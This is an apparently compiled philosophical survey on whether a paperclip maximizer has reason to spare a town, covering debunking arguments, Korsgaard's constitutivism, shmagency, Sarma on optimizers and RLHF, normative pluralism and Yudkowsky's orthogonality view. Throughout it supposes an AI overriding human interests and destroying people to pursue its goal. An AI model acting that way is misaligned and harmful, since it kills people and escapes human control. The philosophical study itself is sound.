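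Philosophers disagree sharply about arguments of this kind, and Dale and Saad note that some reject them because they would also threaten too many other beliefs. Dale and Saad also point out a difficulty for people choosing an AI system's values. A cautious designer might tell the system to follow whichever normative theory is true, instead of giving it human values that evolution may have distorted. But the choice of this instruction is itself a normative judgment, so an argument that undermined all such judgments would undermine this one too.

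Street compares the objectivist to someone who has bought a New York Lottery ticket and insists, before hearing the result, that she has won. There are countless coherent systems of values, and the causes that gave us ours did not depend on which values are correct. If at most a few of these systems are correct, Street concludes, ours is probably not one of them.

Chappell replies that this conclusion depends on giving every system roughly the same chance of being correct. A little probability theory shows how much hangs on this. Let $T_i$ be the hypothesis that system $i$ is the correct one, and let $E$ be the fact that our history led us to accept system $j$. By Bayes' theorem,

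$$P(T_j \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T_j)\,P(T_j)}{\sum_i P(E \mid T_i)\,P(T_i)}.$$

Suppose Street is right and our history would have given us the same values whichever system was correct. Then $P(E \mid T_i)$ is the same for every $i$ and cancels out, leaving $P(T_j \mid E) = P(T_j)$. Learning about evolution therefore leaves our confidence where it should have been beforehand. If there are a thousand systems, all equally likely at the start, ours still has a one in a thousand chance of being correct. If we start 90% confident in systems on which agony is bad, we should stay 90% confident in them.

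Every ticket in a real lottery should get the same chance because we know how the draw works, but no draw decided whether agony is bad. Chappell thinks that agony is overwhelmingly more likely to be bad than good, and that nothing in Street's argument requires anyone to think otherwise. The instruction to treat all systems of value alike would itself be a substantive claim about value, and a strange one. It also isn't clear how to follow it, because there are endlessly many systems. On one, only paperclips have value, on another, only paperclips made on Mondays do, and equal probabilities over an endless list can't add up to one.

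Street can answer that the 90% is suspect because it comes from the attitudes in question. An objectivist has to concede this, but Parfit thought it unreasonable to demand a defence that doesn't rely on those attitudes. He imagined a despot who orders people to show that a clock is right without assuming what time it is. Nobody could do this, but that wouldn't be evidence that the clock was wrong. Chappell adds that Street's own theory makes her conclusion awkward to state. Street thinks objectivists *should* believe they have probably lost. If this follows from their own attitudes, they can reply that they don't assign equal chances. If it holds whatever their attitudes are, Street is relying on the kind of independent norm she rejects.

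Street's best response is probably that objectivists already accept a norm against trusting a source when they have no independent reason to think it reliable. That norm is attractive, and people apply it to pills and lottery tickets, but it is hard to apply to everything at once. Someone who expects the future to be unlike the past could also be perfectly coherent. We have no neutral way to prove to that person that we are right to learn from experience, yet few people stop trusting experience for that reason. Chappell compares our position with that of someone who narrowly escaped being raised in a cult that expected the future to be unlike the past. That person was lucky to acquire good habits of thought, but the conclusions they reach by using those habits aren't lucky guesses.

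This defence shows that an objectivist can coherently be confident that agony is bad. It supports much less confidence about paperclips, because the thought that their abundance is worthless is far less compelling than the thought that agony is bad. It also gives an objectivist no argument that would convince the maximizer. If the maximizer believed in independent reasons and started out 90% confident that paperclips were what mattered, the same calculation would leave it 90% confident too.

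## The view that rational agency itself rules out arbitrary goals

To convince the maximizer, an argument would have to start from something the maximizer already accepts. Kantians, who look for the basis of morality in practical reason itself, think they have such an argument. They hold that nobody can pursue a goal without accepting certain standards, and that these standards favor some goals over others. On their view, the maximizer seems coherent only because we haven't worked out everything its commitments imply, including that it must not destroy a town to make paperclips.

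This is a form of constitutivism, and its best-known defender is Christine Korsgaard. She argues that a requirement to take the means to one's ends presupposes standards for choosing those ends. She also argues that anyone who values anything must value the capacity to set ends, in other people as well as in themselves.

### Willing an end

Most philosophers agree that practical reason requires people to take the means to their ends, but disagree about whether it requires anything more. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (first published in 1997), Korsgaard (2008) asks why this requirement has authority. She concludes that it could have none unless reason also required people to have certain ends.

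Her reasoning depends on the idea that a requirement must be something people can violate. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, distinguishes violations from factual mistakes like the gin drinker's, which involve nothing wrong with the will. Suppose people failed to take the means to their ends only because of such mistakes. Telling a friend that she ought to see a dentist would then only predict that she would go if she understood the state of her tooth. But people might just as predictably cry and stamp their feet when criticised, and reason wouldn't require that.

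*The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001), a Humean defence of instrumental reason, opens with the king in *The Little Prince*, who wants obedience so badly that he orders the prince to yawn after learning that the prince can't help it. A principle that nobody could break would, like that order, have little or no authority.

An end can't just be whatever a person most wants at the time. Suppose the friend wants to save her tooth but stays at home because her fear of the drill is stronger. If her end is whatever moves her most, then her end was to avoid the drill, and she took effective means to it. We can say that she failed only if she had *willed* to save the tooth, meaning that she had set herself to bring it about. To stand by that when the fear comes, she needs to think that the tooth is worth the pain, whatever she feels on the day. The requirement to take the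 means therefore binds only someone who treats the end as worth pursuing, which requires some standard for judging ends.

The maximizer never fails to take the means to its end. If it can't fail to order steel once it sees that it needs some, then by Korsgaard's reasoning the instrumental principle merely describes how it works. If it could fail but never does, then it must treat paperclips as worth making, which it could readily accept. Its standard might be that ends are good to the extent that achieving them produces paperclips, and nothing in the argument shows that this standard is wrong. At most, the argument shows that the maximizer can't defend what it does by appealing to coherence alone and must also claim that paperclips matter.

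Some philosophers reject an earlier step in this argument. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees that rational agents have a capacity for choice that goes beyond having beliefs and desires, but he finds Korsgaard's claim that every choice of an end is a normative commitment extremely ambitious. The claim seems to conflict with ordinary weakness of will, since a smoker can decide to have a cigarette, walk to the shop and buy a packet while thinking throughout that smoking isn't worth it.

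*Against All Reason?* goes further and denies that there is any instrumental norm of reason. People would have to be able to violate such a norm, but we would also have to be able to reasonably expect them to follow it, and the paper finds no version that meets both conditions. It argues instead that the requirement to take particular means comes from people's desires. If that is right, Korsgaard has no general requirement from which to infer standards for ends.

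Her reasoning is more effective against the view, common in economics, that rationality consists in satisfying one's desires as fully as possible overall. Kant discusses a man with gout who is tempted by food that is bad for him. The man can use the instrumental principle to work out how to get the food or how to protect his health, but the principle doesn't require him to give up one desire for the sake of a larger total. Anyone who thinks he should must therefore believe that the total is good. This criticism doesn't apply to the maximizer, because it has only one desire. An agent that wanted both paperclips and a full count of the sand would have more difficulty avoiding it.

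### Practical identity and humanity

Korsgaard's argument for valuing humanity begins with self-consciousness. She thinks that other animals simply act on their desires, whereas people can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. A man who wants to walk out of a dull meeting can wonder whether he should. The strength of his desire doesn't settle whether he should, so he needs some principle for deciding which desires to act on, and he will regard that principle as expressing who he is.

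She calls the relevant conception of oneself a *practical identity*, a description under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living, such as being someone's friend, a believer or a psychiatrist. These identities give people reasons, and they create obligations by forbidding certain acts. A psychiatrist who passed on her patients' secrets could no longer think of herself in the way that made her work worth doing.

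Korsgaard accepts that her argument so far is compatible with almost any identity. A knight may think that his honour requires him to kill a man who has insulted him, and an egoist may think of herself as the steward of her own interests. Korsgaard distinguishes the categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles we could will as laws, from the moral law, which tells us to act on principles that all rational beings could agree to follow together. The categorical imperative alone doesn't settle whose interests the laws must take into account. An agent that thought of itself as a maker of paperclips and always did whatever produced the most of them would be following a law of some kind.

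The further argument is meant to close this gap:

1. Nobody can act without treating some of their ends as worth pursuing.
2. Those ends are not valuable in themselves. They matter because they matter to the person who has them.
3. So anyone who acts must treat themselves, as a being that sets ends and needs an identity in order to act, as valuable. Korsgaard calls this valuing one's own humanity.
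4. Other people have the same capacity, so everyone must value it in them too.

If this argument works, a maximizer that destroys a town is inconsistent, because it treats the source of its own goal's value as worthless.

Korsgaard doesn't rest (4) on consistency alone. Consistency might require me to admit that your humanity gives *you* reasons, just as mine gives me reasons, but I could admit that and still ignore your reasons. Even if consistency did require me to respect you, I would owe that respect to myself, when I should owe it to you. Samuel (2022), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, gives the example of someone who privately promises to smile at strangers more often. If they break the promise because they feel grouchy, they haven't wronged the stranger who walks past.

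Korsgaard's solution is that reasons are public, as meanings are. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that there can't be a language that only one person could understand, and she thinks the same is true of reasons. In her example, you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. You realise that you would resent it and think your tormentor had a reason to stop. She argues that because you can't hear words you understand as mere noise, you have already acknowledged that the stranger is someone, as you are, and that you have a reason to stop.

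### The step the maximizer would refuse

The maximizer would most naturally reject (2). If it has a view about why paperclips matter, it probably thinks they matter no matter who wants them, because it wants them to exist even after it has been scrapped. It would then see its own capacity to set ends as useful equipment, and would melt itself down if that led to more paperclips.

This refusal doesn't seem incoherent. Korsgaard thinks it is a mistake to believe that ends are valuable in themselves, but even if she is right, the mistake is a philosophical one, and Parfit held a similar belief about agony without contradicting himself. The maximizer's intentions, beliefs about means and preferences would still fit together. And if it has no opinions about value and just acts to increase the number of paperclips, it doesn't even accept (1). *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach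 to ethics* observes that her arguments start from something that all agents unavoidably do. The argument about humanity starts from agents representing their ends as good, and it isn't obvious that every agent does this.

The inference to (3) is also doubtful. Even if paperclips mattered only because the maximizer wanted them, the maximizer itself might not matter, since something can give a status to other things without having it. A registrar, for example, can marry a couple without being married. Andrea Sangiovanni, Paul Guyer and Rae Langton have all criticised the step from valuing one's ends to valuing oneself, and *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy’s Objective Value* defends a modified version of it against them. A modified version would need to show why the source of an end's value must be valuable for its own sake and not just as a condition of something else.

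Finally, the maximizer could understand every word the townspeople said and still not share their reasons. If they begged it to stop, it would learn that they objected, why, and probably what they would do next, and it would plan accordingly. Korsgaard is right that people find it hard to treat one another this way, but that may be because of human nature. An agent that lacked our susceptibility to other people's demands would not contradict itself by disregarding them.

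### Systematic justification

Julia Markovits, in her 2014 book *Moral Reason*, defends a similar conclusion without relying on Korsgaard's account of identity. As *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?* (Sobel 2016) reconstructs her argument, she begins with a claim many subjectivists would accept, that what people value after deliberating well gives them reasons, and asks why it does. A woman who values pomegranates and Parcheesi might say it is just a fact that each gives her reasons. Markovits thinks a long list of such unrelated facts would be arbitrary and dogmatic, and that a rational person would look for something that unified them. The best explanation, Markovits argues, is that people's ends matter because the people themselves matter. Since other people matter in the same way, their ends give the woman reasons too.

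Markovits imagines coming to care only about stamp collecting. Her values would be perfectly systematic, but she would be dismissing most other people's sense of what is valuable and could not defend doing so. An agent that maximizes an arbitrary final goal is in much the same position.

Sobel replies that a subjectivist can also give a unified explanation, namely that whatever an agent values after good deliberation gives *that agent* reasons. Others can understand and adopt this general principle, and it doesn't favour anyone. The stamp collector who accepts it isn't claiming that she alone has seen the truth about value. Markovits suspects that nobody could recognise such reasons without also recognising some value that gives reasons to everyone, but Sobel finds no argument for this that a coherent agent would have to accept.

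He also points out that "incoherent" can mean either inconsistent or insufficiently systematic. A person with a jumble of unrelated ends may have a rational defect without contradicting herself. Michael Smith's appeal to systematic unity faces the same problem, which is especially clear with the maximizer, because an agent with one final goal is about as unified as an agent can be. If unity were what mattered, people who care about several unrelated things, such as their children and chess, would be more open to rational criticism than the maximizer.

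### Shmagents

So far the maximizer has accepted that if it is an agent, it must follow whatever norms are part of agency. Enoch (2006) argues in *Agency, shmagency* that it needn't accept this. The rules of chess specify how a knight moves, but they bind only people who have some reason to play chess, and the rules don't supply that reason. Enoch imagines someone who treats agency the same way. If nothing counts as an action unless it aims at a certain kind of unity, or respects humanity, this person will settle for being a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without that aim, and will ask what reason there is to be an agent instead.

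The usual reply is that nobody can step outside agency as they can step away from a chessboard. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, gives two grounds for this. First, agency has the largest jurisdiction of any activity, because anyone who plays chess, runs a business or changes careers is also acting as an agent. Second, agency is closed under reflection, because anyone who asks whether there is reason to go on being an agent is already asking for and weighing reasons, which is what agents do. People can deliberately end their agency, by suicide for example, but they are still weighing reasons when they decide whether to do so, and they will have to take means to carry out the decision. A shmagent that asked Enoch's question in earnest would therefore be an agent.

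Enoch replies that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to care about winning it, and that a person can play half-heartedly or under protest. Two later papers therefore take different approaches. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where agency's norm gets its authority.

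The reply that agency is inescapable seems to work against a shmagent that argues, but the maximizer doesn't need to argue with anyone. Ferrero grants that there can be entities that are utterly indifferent to agency, and says they are no threat to constitutivism because they don't challenge it. That may be so, but then constitutivists can't criticise them either. In *Constitutivism, Moral*, Ferrero notes that knowing what makes a knife good doesn't tell us whether we have reason to do anything with good knives. We might have conclusive reason to destroy a perfect one. Similarly, if the maximizer is only a shmagent, its falling short as an agent doesn't show that it is doing anything it has reason not to do.

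It is also unclear which conception of agency is inescapable. Anyone who asks for reasons must plausibly be able to recognise and weigh them, but it is much less plausible that they must respect the humanity of everyone they meet. If a constitutivist argues that the maximizer can't opt out of agency because agency only requires recognising and weighing reasons, they must derive the norm of respect from that requirement alone.

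### Street's dilemma

Street also raises this difficulty. Her own theory starts from the standpoint of valuing, but she denies that this standpoint yields any particular value by itself. If a Kantian says that any agent must value their own humanity, Street asks what "must" means.

The claim that an agent must value its humanity might mean that every agent has a reason to do so, whatever else it cares about. But that assumes the kind of attitude-independent reason that Kantians were hoping to explain. Or the claim might state a conceptual truth, as when we say that a parent must have children. A man without children is not a parent, but he breaks no rule of parenthood. In the same way, a creature that valued nothing would not be an agent, and it would have no reason to start valuing things.

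A Kantian can reply that the "must" is the ordinary one that connects means with ends. Most means are useful only for some ends, but a few are necessary for every end. Nobody can pursue anything without being alive and having at least some freedom to act. So every agent has a reason to want these things, whatever its ends. Street can hardly find such reasons mysterious, because she also thinks that valuing an end involves seeing reason to take the means to it.

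This reply shows that Street's two readings are not the only ones, but it does very little to support the Kantian view. By this argument, someone intent on suicide has a reason to stay alive only until it is done. The maximizer has a reason to protect its ability to plan for as long as that ability yields more paperclips than melting down its parts would. It has no similar reason to protect its ability to choose new final goals, since a new goal might lead it to make fewer paperclips. These reasons also concern only its own abilities. To show that it has reasons to consider the townspeople, the Kantian would have to add something like Korsgaard's argument that reasons are public, which the maximizer can resist, as already discussed.

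Samuel reports something like a consensus that nothing substantive follows from a theory of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial. Samuel thinks this misses the purpose of Kantian constructivism, which is to explain how moral reasons apply to agents without seeming irrelevant to them. But that explanation still requires some account of agency, and Samuel proposes a social one, on which being an agent involves standing in relations of mutual recognition with others. A maximizer that treated everyone it met as an obstacle or a tool would have no such relations. On this account, it is hard to see how the maximizer could be an agent, and therefore how it could be mistaken about its reasons.

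### Whether an optimizer has reasons

Everyone in the debate so far has assumed that the maximizer can have reasons. Korsgaard's own theory gives some grounds for doubting this. The maximizer can examine its plans, and even its own code, but only by estimating how many paperclips they will produce. It may never step back and ask whether the fact that an act would produce a paperclip is a reason to do it. In that respect it would be closer to her picture of other animals than of people.

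Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, a paper from February, argues more directly that no system built entirely around optimization can be governed by norms. Sarma distinguishes agents from instruments and says that an agent must meet two conditions:

- *Incommensurability*: it treats some boundaries as absolute, so that crossing them is forbidden and not merely costly.
- *Apophatic responsiveness*: it stops what it is doing when it detects that it is about to cross such a boundary, even if continuing has the highest expected value.

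Sarma illustrates this with an aircraft whose instruments give contradictory readings in a storm. An autopilot keeps calculating the best course from data that no longer make sense. A human pilot recognises that it would be wrong to go on like this and stops relying on the instruments, without having calculated that stopping scores slightly better than continuing.

The paper's main target is language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns from these rankings to give each answer a single score, and further training adjusts the first model to earn higher scores. Because that score has to combine accuracy, politeness and safety, Sarma concludes that such a model can trade these values against one another but can't treat any of them as absolute.

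The conclusion applies even more clearly to the paperclip maximizer, and the axioms of expected utility show why. Let A be an outcome with extra paperclips, B the present situation and C an outcome in which the agent has crossed some boundary. An agent that treated the boundary as absolute would choose B over any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. But continuity requires that there be some probability $p$, between 0 and 1, at which the agent is indifferent:

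$$p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(C) = u(B).$$

If the utilities of A, B and C are 100, 99 and −900, then $p$ is 0.999, and the agent will accept any risk of C below one in a thousand to get A rather than B. Making C worse lowers the risk it will accept but never reduces it to zero. So an agent whose preferences over all outcomes satisfy the axioms, as the maximizer's do by stipulation, has no absolute boundaries. On Sarma's view, the maximizer's coherence would therefore help to show that it isn't an agent, even though that coherence was supposed to show that it has reasons.

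If Sarma is right, the maximizer is an instrument, which can be efficient or dangerous without having reason to do anything. It has no reason to make paperclips, and it isn't ignoring better reasons to do something else. Subjectivists and objectivists would both have misdescribed it, and the argument from coherence would fail because it assumes that there is something the maximizer has most reason to do.

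But Sarma's conditions are very demanding. Many people think that any consideration could be outweighed if enough were at stake. A doctor who would break any rule to prevent a great enough disaster is not an instrument, and she clearly has reason to do some things. Sarma allows that human agents also optimize, as long as optimizing doesn't determine everything they do. Yet if the doctor gradually came to weigh everything on one scale, it would be strange to say that at some point her patients' pain stopped giving her reasons.

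Inferring how a system works from how developers train it also requires further argument. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) defends the opposite conclusion about language models. She relies on functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their causal roles and not by what they are made of. She argues that people who dismiss language models as text predictors confuse the training objective with the mechanism that training produces, since the best way to predict text may be to build a working model of the world and reason with it. In her view, current reasoning models already respond to reasons in a weak sense and count as emergent agents. The distinction between objective and mechanism also counts against Sarma, because a system trained to earn a high score may do more than maximize a score.

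This doesn't help the maximizer directly, since by definition it does nothing but maximize. But it might still be weakly responsive to reasons, which usually means that in at least one possible situation it would recognise a good reason to act differently and would act on it. When the maximizer learns that a furnace is about to explode, it shuts the furnace down, because an explosion would mean fewer paperclips. A subjectivist will say that it responded to the only reason it had, while an objectivist will say that it responded to one reason but missed another, that people are standing next to the furnace.

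## The view that no standard of reasons is authoritative

The subjectivist and the objectivist disagree about which facts gave the maximizer a reason to shut down the furnace, but both assume that this question has one answer. Pluralists about normative standards reject that assumption. By the standard of paperclip production, the maximizer ought to build its next factory where the town stands, and by the standard of morality it ought not to. By the standard of prudence, it ought to do whatever is good for itself, if anything is. Pluralists think each verdict is correct by its own standard, and that there is no further fact about which one the maximizer really ought to follow.

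If pluralists are right, the conclusion of the argument from coherence is ambiguous. "The maximizer does what it has most reason to do" is true but trivial if it means most reason by the standard of paperclips, and false if it means most moral reason. If it means most reason independent of any particular standard, pluralists doubt that it means anything definite.

### Too many oughts

Baker, in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, defends pluralism with Plato's story of Gyges, who has a ring that makes him invisible. Gyges would be better off if he murdered the king and took the throne, so prudentially he ought to, but morally he ought not to. Baker argues that Gyges's trouble came from having too many oughts, so it is unclear how it would help to add what he ought to do *simpliciter*, or full stop, though that is a natural question to ask. If he ought simpliciter to kill the king, the murder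 is still immoral, and he now has three verdicts to consider.

The extra ought helps only if it outranks the others. Philosophers say that it "overrides" or "trumps" them, or that it has more "authority", but these are metaphors from politics and card games. Baker thinks that attempts to state the claim literally fail in one of two ways. The claim might be that Gyges ought to follow the extra ought and not the prudential one. This leaves open which sense of "ought" is meant, and in the prudential sense he ought to follow prudence. Or the claim might be that the extra ought is the one that will in fact move him, but then a strong enough desire would have the same authority.

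Evan Tiffany, whose work Baker discusses, reaches a similar view from the variety of reasons people give. They cite the law, good manners, beauty and their own desires, with no obvious scale for comparing these. How people combine such considerations is a matter for psychology, but Tiffany thinks they can decide how they *should* combine them only from some standpoint, and there are many standpoints. This is a problem for Behrends's hybrid theory, which weighs the paperclips a factory would add against the loss of a town. That weighing needs a rate of exchange between the two. The maximizer and the townspeople would set different rates, and on Tiffany's view neither rate is authoritative.

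David Copp tried to prove that no standard could be supreme. He argued that if a standard S is supreme, some standard R must rank it first. If R is S itself, the ranking is unimpressive, since the paperclip standard would also rank itself first. If R is a different standard, it must be more authoritative than S, so S isn't supreme. Baker accepts the conclusion but rejects the argument, because S's supremacy might be a basic fact that doesn't depend on any standard's ranking. Baker objects instead that nobody has explained what supremacy would be.

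### Whether authority answers any need

Some standards seem to matter less than others. *Authoritative Normativity* (McPherson and Plunkett 2024) gives the example of a seven-year-old who has a rule that everyone in her treehouse must wear a hat. An adult who looks in without one to announce dinner has broken the rule, but it doesn't matter at all. People can comply with the rule or break it, but it lacks "authoritative normativity", meaning that it doesn't determine what anyone really ought to do.

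McPherson (2017), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, describes what would be lost without the idea of an authoritative "ought". Suppose you conclude that morality requires you to stay and help someone, while prudence favours taking the money and running. You then ask yourself what you ought to do. You can't be asking what you morally or prudentially ought to do, because you already know. If there is no other "ought", you have nothing left to ask, though the question seems real and difficult. The old question of whether people always ought to do what morality requires would also be trivial, since the answer is yes if "ought" is moral and no if it is prudential.

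Howard and Laskowski (2025), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, argue that people can keep these questions without the notion of authority. They distinguish two ways of thinking about moral and prudential oughts. On the *domain view*, morality and prudence are standpoints from which someone can weigh all the reasons, each with its own emphasis. When the standpoints conflict, resolving the conflict requires a higher standpoint with authority over both. On the *subset view*, which they prefer, moral reasons are some of the reasons there are, and prudential reasons are others. What you morally ought to do is what the moral reasons favour when considered alone. To find out what to do, you weigh all the reasons together.

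On this view, reasons need no special authority. Drunk driving is a serious wrong because it kills people, and calling this reason authoritative adds nothing. Howard and Laskowski call authoritative normativity "a solution in search of a problem" and compare the search for it to a mistake Gilbert Ryle described, in which a tourist who has seen all the Oxford colleges asks where the university is.

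Baker had already challenged this picture by asking whether "all the reasons" include reasons of etiquette, or reasons that come from the Mafia's code of silence. If they don't, someone has to explain what the excluded reasons lack, and authority is the obvious candidate. If they do, then a mafioso has a genuine reason to torture an informer, because it would send a message. Howard and Laskowski reply that only mafiosi who accept the code have such reasons, and that immoral reasons, though genuine, tend to be very weak.

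By the same logic, the maximizer might have some reason of its own to make paperclips. But the deaths in the town would give any agent a reason not to build the factory, and presumably a much weightier one. This gives a final verdict against the maximizer. That verdict assumes that people's deaths give reasons to every agent, including one that doesn't care about them. Subjectivists like Street deny this, and the view that no standard of reasons is authoritative doesn't settle who is right.

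McPherson and Plunkett object that taking everything into account can't be what makes an ought special, since even verdicts under the treehouse rules could depend on all the facts. There is more than one way to consider all things, and the maximizer is perhaps a clearer example than the treehouse rules. It considers every fact, including the townspeople's pain, the promises it has made and the law, and weighs each by its effect on the number of paperclips.

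Howard and Laskowski would answer that only one of these ways gives the true answer to the question of what to do, just as only one city is the capital of France. They acknowledge that this assumes the question has a true answer, which pluralists deny. So their argument works against philosophers who want both a final ought and a special authority to support it, but it gives pluralists no reason to accept a final ought.

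### What a paperclip maximizer computes

So far this report has described the maximizer as following a standard of its own, as people follow morality or etiquette. Yudkowsky thinks this description is useful but misleading.

He starts from Hume's observation that conclusions about what ought to be done always seem to rest on some earlier premise about what ought to be done. Yudkowsky suggests that words like "ought" and "better" refer to a ranking, which he writes as $<_V$. To say that it is better to go outside than to stay inside is to say

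$$\text{staying inside} <_V \text{going outside}.$$

He leaves open what this ranking is. Simple facts, such as that it is sunny, don't involve it.

The simpler description of the maximizer is that it uses another ranking, $>_{\text{paperclips}}$, where people would use $<_V$. This explains why it can be excellent at metallurgy, since facts about metal don't depend on either ranking. But it makes the maximizer seem to be arguing with people. They then want to ask why such an intelligent agent can't see that human values are better justified than its own, and whether they really are if it can't.

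In Yudkowsky's deeper description, the maximizer deals only with questions of fact. Suppose it expects nine million paperclips from a factory on the site of the town and eight million from one in an empty field. It compares the two numbers and builds on the town. Both estimates may be correct, and it has never judged that the townspeople are worthless or that paperclips are valuable. It doesn't disagree with the townspeople about the value of their lives, just as a librarian who shelves books by height doesn't disagree with a critic about which books are good.

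The paperclip maximizer also has no view about justification. Let $\ll_W$ rank systems of value by how well justified they are. Yudkowsky thinks it repeats the error to imagine that the maximizer has its own version of this ranking, with paperclips first. Even when the maximizer rewrites its own code, it never considers whether the new code would be justified.

This is why the maximizer's success is no evidence that its goal is a good one. Nothing in the machine responds to whether making paperclips is justified, so it is just as likely to outwit everyone and fill the world with them either way. As in Chappell's reply to Street, evidence that is equally likely whether or not a claim is true should not change our confidence in the claim. Yudkowsky also says that even if all systems of value were equally unjustified, nobody could discover this by watching the maximizer, because it never considers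 whether its goal is justified.

The argument applies only to a machine like Yudkowsky's maximizer, which has no opinion about reasons and so is neither right nor wrong about value. A maximizer that valued paperclips in Street's sense would have an opinion about reasons, and that opinion could be wrong.

### Why this is not relativism

Yudkowsky says that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply relativism. A relativist might say that the maximizer should destroy the town relative to its values and shouldn't relative to ours, and that neither verdict is more correct. One way to see why the thesis doesn't imply this is to suppose, though Yudkowsky leaves it open, that "should" always has the content it has when people use it, whoever they are talking about. What the maximizer should do then depends on $<_V$, and by that standard it should leave the town alone.

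What the maximizer would say doesn't change what it should do. If people had used the word "prime" for all the odd numbers, nine would still be divisible by three. If programmers had taught the maximizer to produce the sentence "I should build the factory" whenever a factory would yield the most paperclips, the sentence would be true in its language, but it would be about paperclips, and the maximizer still wouldn't be doing what it should.

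Some people will find this too easy. Suppose the maximizer calls an act "clippish" if it leads to the most paperclips. It is then just as true that the townspeople don't do what is clippish, and one can ask why that is any less bad than failing to do what one should. People can answer that failing to do what one should often leaves others dead or in pain, and that this is bad. But "worse" and "bad" also have human content, and the maximizer has its own substitutes for them. A pluralist will see two standards here, each better by its own measure.

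### Knowing what one ought to do

Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that the difficulty may not depend on words. Timothy Williamson's 2025 book defends the view that people's claims about value often express truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that people know many of these truths. Clarke-Doane agrees, but he thinks such knowledge can't settle what to do, as many philosophers wanted it to.

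He imagines a case in which we ought to kill one person to save five, in any sense of "ought" one likes, including "all things considered". In this case, we also have another property, which he calls "ought-twin", and we ought-twin *not* to kill the one. Someone who knew both facts could still wonder which to act on. Pointing out that we ought to do what we ought to do wouldn't settle the question, since it is equally true that we ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do.

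G. E. Moore argued that whatever natural feature a thing has, one can still ask whether the thing is good. Clarke-Doane goes further, arguing that even when people know what is good and what they ought to do, they can still ask what to do.

Clarke-Doane doubts that "ought" would be more authoritative than "ought-twin" even if it marked a deeper division in reality. If being deep in this sense is a normative matter, then depth has a twin too, and if it isn't, it seems irrelevant. He borrows an example from Matti Eklund about two communities that use "tasty" for different foods. If one community's word turned out to track the presence of a certain chemical element, this would hardly show that its members had better taste.

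Eklund himself objected to an earlier version of the argument in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2020). Say that someone "ought-plus" to do something if they ought to do it and it isn't helping a person across the street on a Thursday. This property is very similar to ought, but its existence gives nobody a reason to hesitate to help a person across the street on a Thursday. So the mere existence of other properties like ought doesn't unsettle deliberation about what one ought to do.

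The challenge is harder to dismiss if people could live by one of these properties. Risberg (2023), in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, discusses another of Eklund's cases, in which a community uses a concept *ought\** exactly as we use *ought*, but the two concepts apply to different acts. Its members do what they judge they ought\* to do, and they criticise and resent those who don't. A society of reflective people devoted to paperclips would be an example, but Yudkowsky's maximizer isn't, because it doesn't judge or resent anyone.

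Risberg and Clarke-Doane both conclude that an intention, not a belief, ultimately answers the question of what to do. This is a form of non-cognitivism, the view that a certain kind of attitude does not describe the world. Risberg adds that the question therefore has no true answer.

Baker doubts that there is anything one ought simpliciter to do, whereas Clarke-Doane is willing to grant that there is and that we know what it is. An objectivist could therefore accept Clarke-Doane's argument and still say that the maximizer has most reason to spare the town. But the objectivist would have to give up the hope that knowing this could, by itself, settle anyone's deliberation.

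### Whether deliberation needs one final ought

Many philosophers think that deliberation makes no sense without a final ought. In an example from Judith Thomson that Baker discusses, Alfred is ill and the only cure tastes awful. He asks whether he really ought to take it. If we reply that he ought to take it for his health and ought not to take it for his enjoyment, he will probably repeat the question.

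Baker suggests that Alfred wants us to offer him an ought that will move him to act. Someone who can't decide where to eat may ask a friend to name a restaurant in the hope of hearing a suggestion they like, rather than because there is a correct one. This account is plausible for some requests for advice, but less so if Alfred already feels strongly inclined to leave the medicine and worries that this would be a mistake. In that case he doesn't need anything to move him, and he may be hoping that we will tell him not to do what he feels like doing.

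Brown (2023), in *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter*, argues that pluralists can't explain why Gyges has a problem. It can be true both that he morally ought to spare the king and that he prudentially ought to kill him, so he doesn't contradict himself by believing both. The beliefs conflict only if each commits him to acting on it, and Brown denies that they do. McPherson and Plunkett illustrate how an ought can fail to commit anyone with the example of a chess player whose tournament hall has caught fire. A viewer at home can truly say that the player ought to sacrifice her bishop, but this has no bearing on whether she should head for the exit.

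Brown holds that only judgments about what one ought simpliciter to do involve a commitment to act, because that concept's role is to settle, non-arbitrarily, what to do. The moral ought concerns what one ought simpliciter to do if only moral considerations were in play. This gives a literal meaning to the talk of authority that Baker found metaphorical. Allan Gibbard makes a related point about ordinary speech. If someone said they had figured out what they ought to do, and had also figured out what to do, you would struggle to see the difference.

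Clarke-Doane replies to the claim that what one ought to do and what to do are the same question. If it is a *fact* that believing one ought to do something settles what to do, then there is a counterpart to settling, and the problem returns. If "settles" instead expresses a commitment, the problem stops, but a commitment rather than knowledge has closed the question. Gibbard, a non-cognitivist, can accept this, but it is harder for realists like Williamson to accept.

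A pluralist can also agree with Brown that Gyges' deliberation has to end in one decision, since he can't both kill the king and spare him. But that doesn't show that some standard makes one decision correct for everyone. Tiffany compares loyalty to morality or self-interest with support for an ice hockey team. A partisan of morality will spare the king and a partisan of self-interest will kill him, and each has settled what to do. To show that one of them is mistaken, Brown needs to claim that any concept with the role of settling what to do is about the same thing, namely whatever justifies acting. Brown admits that this claim depends on a disputed theory of how concepts get their content.

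Even philosophers who believe in authority are not sure it is unified. In *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) take seriously the possibility that several ideas of authority are equally good and can conflict. For example, one idea might imply that people really ought to do what is impartially best, and another that they really ought to do what is best for themselves.

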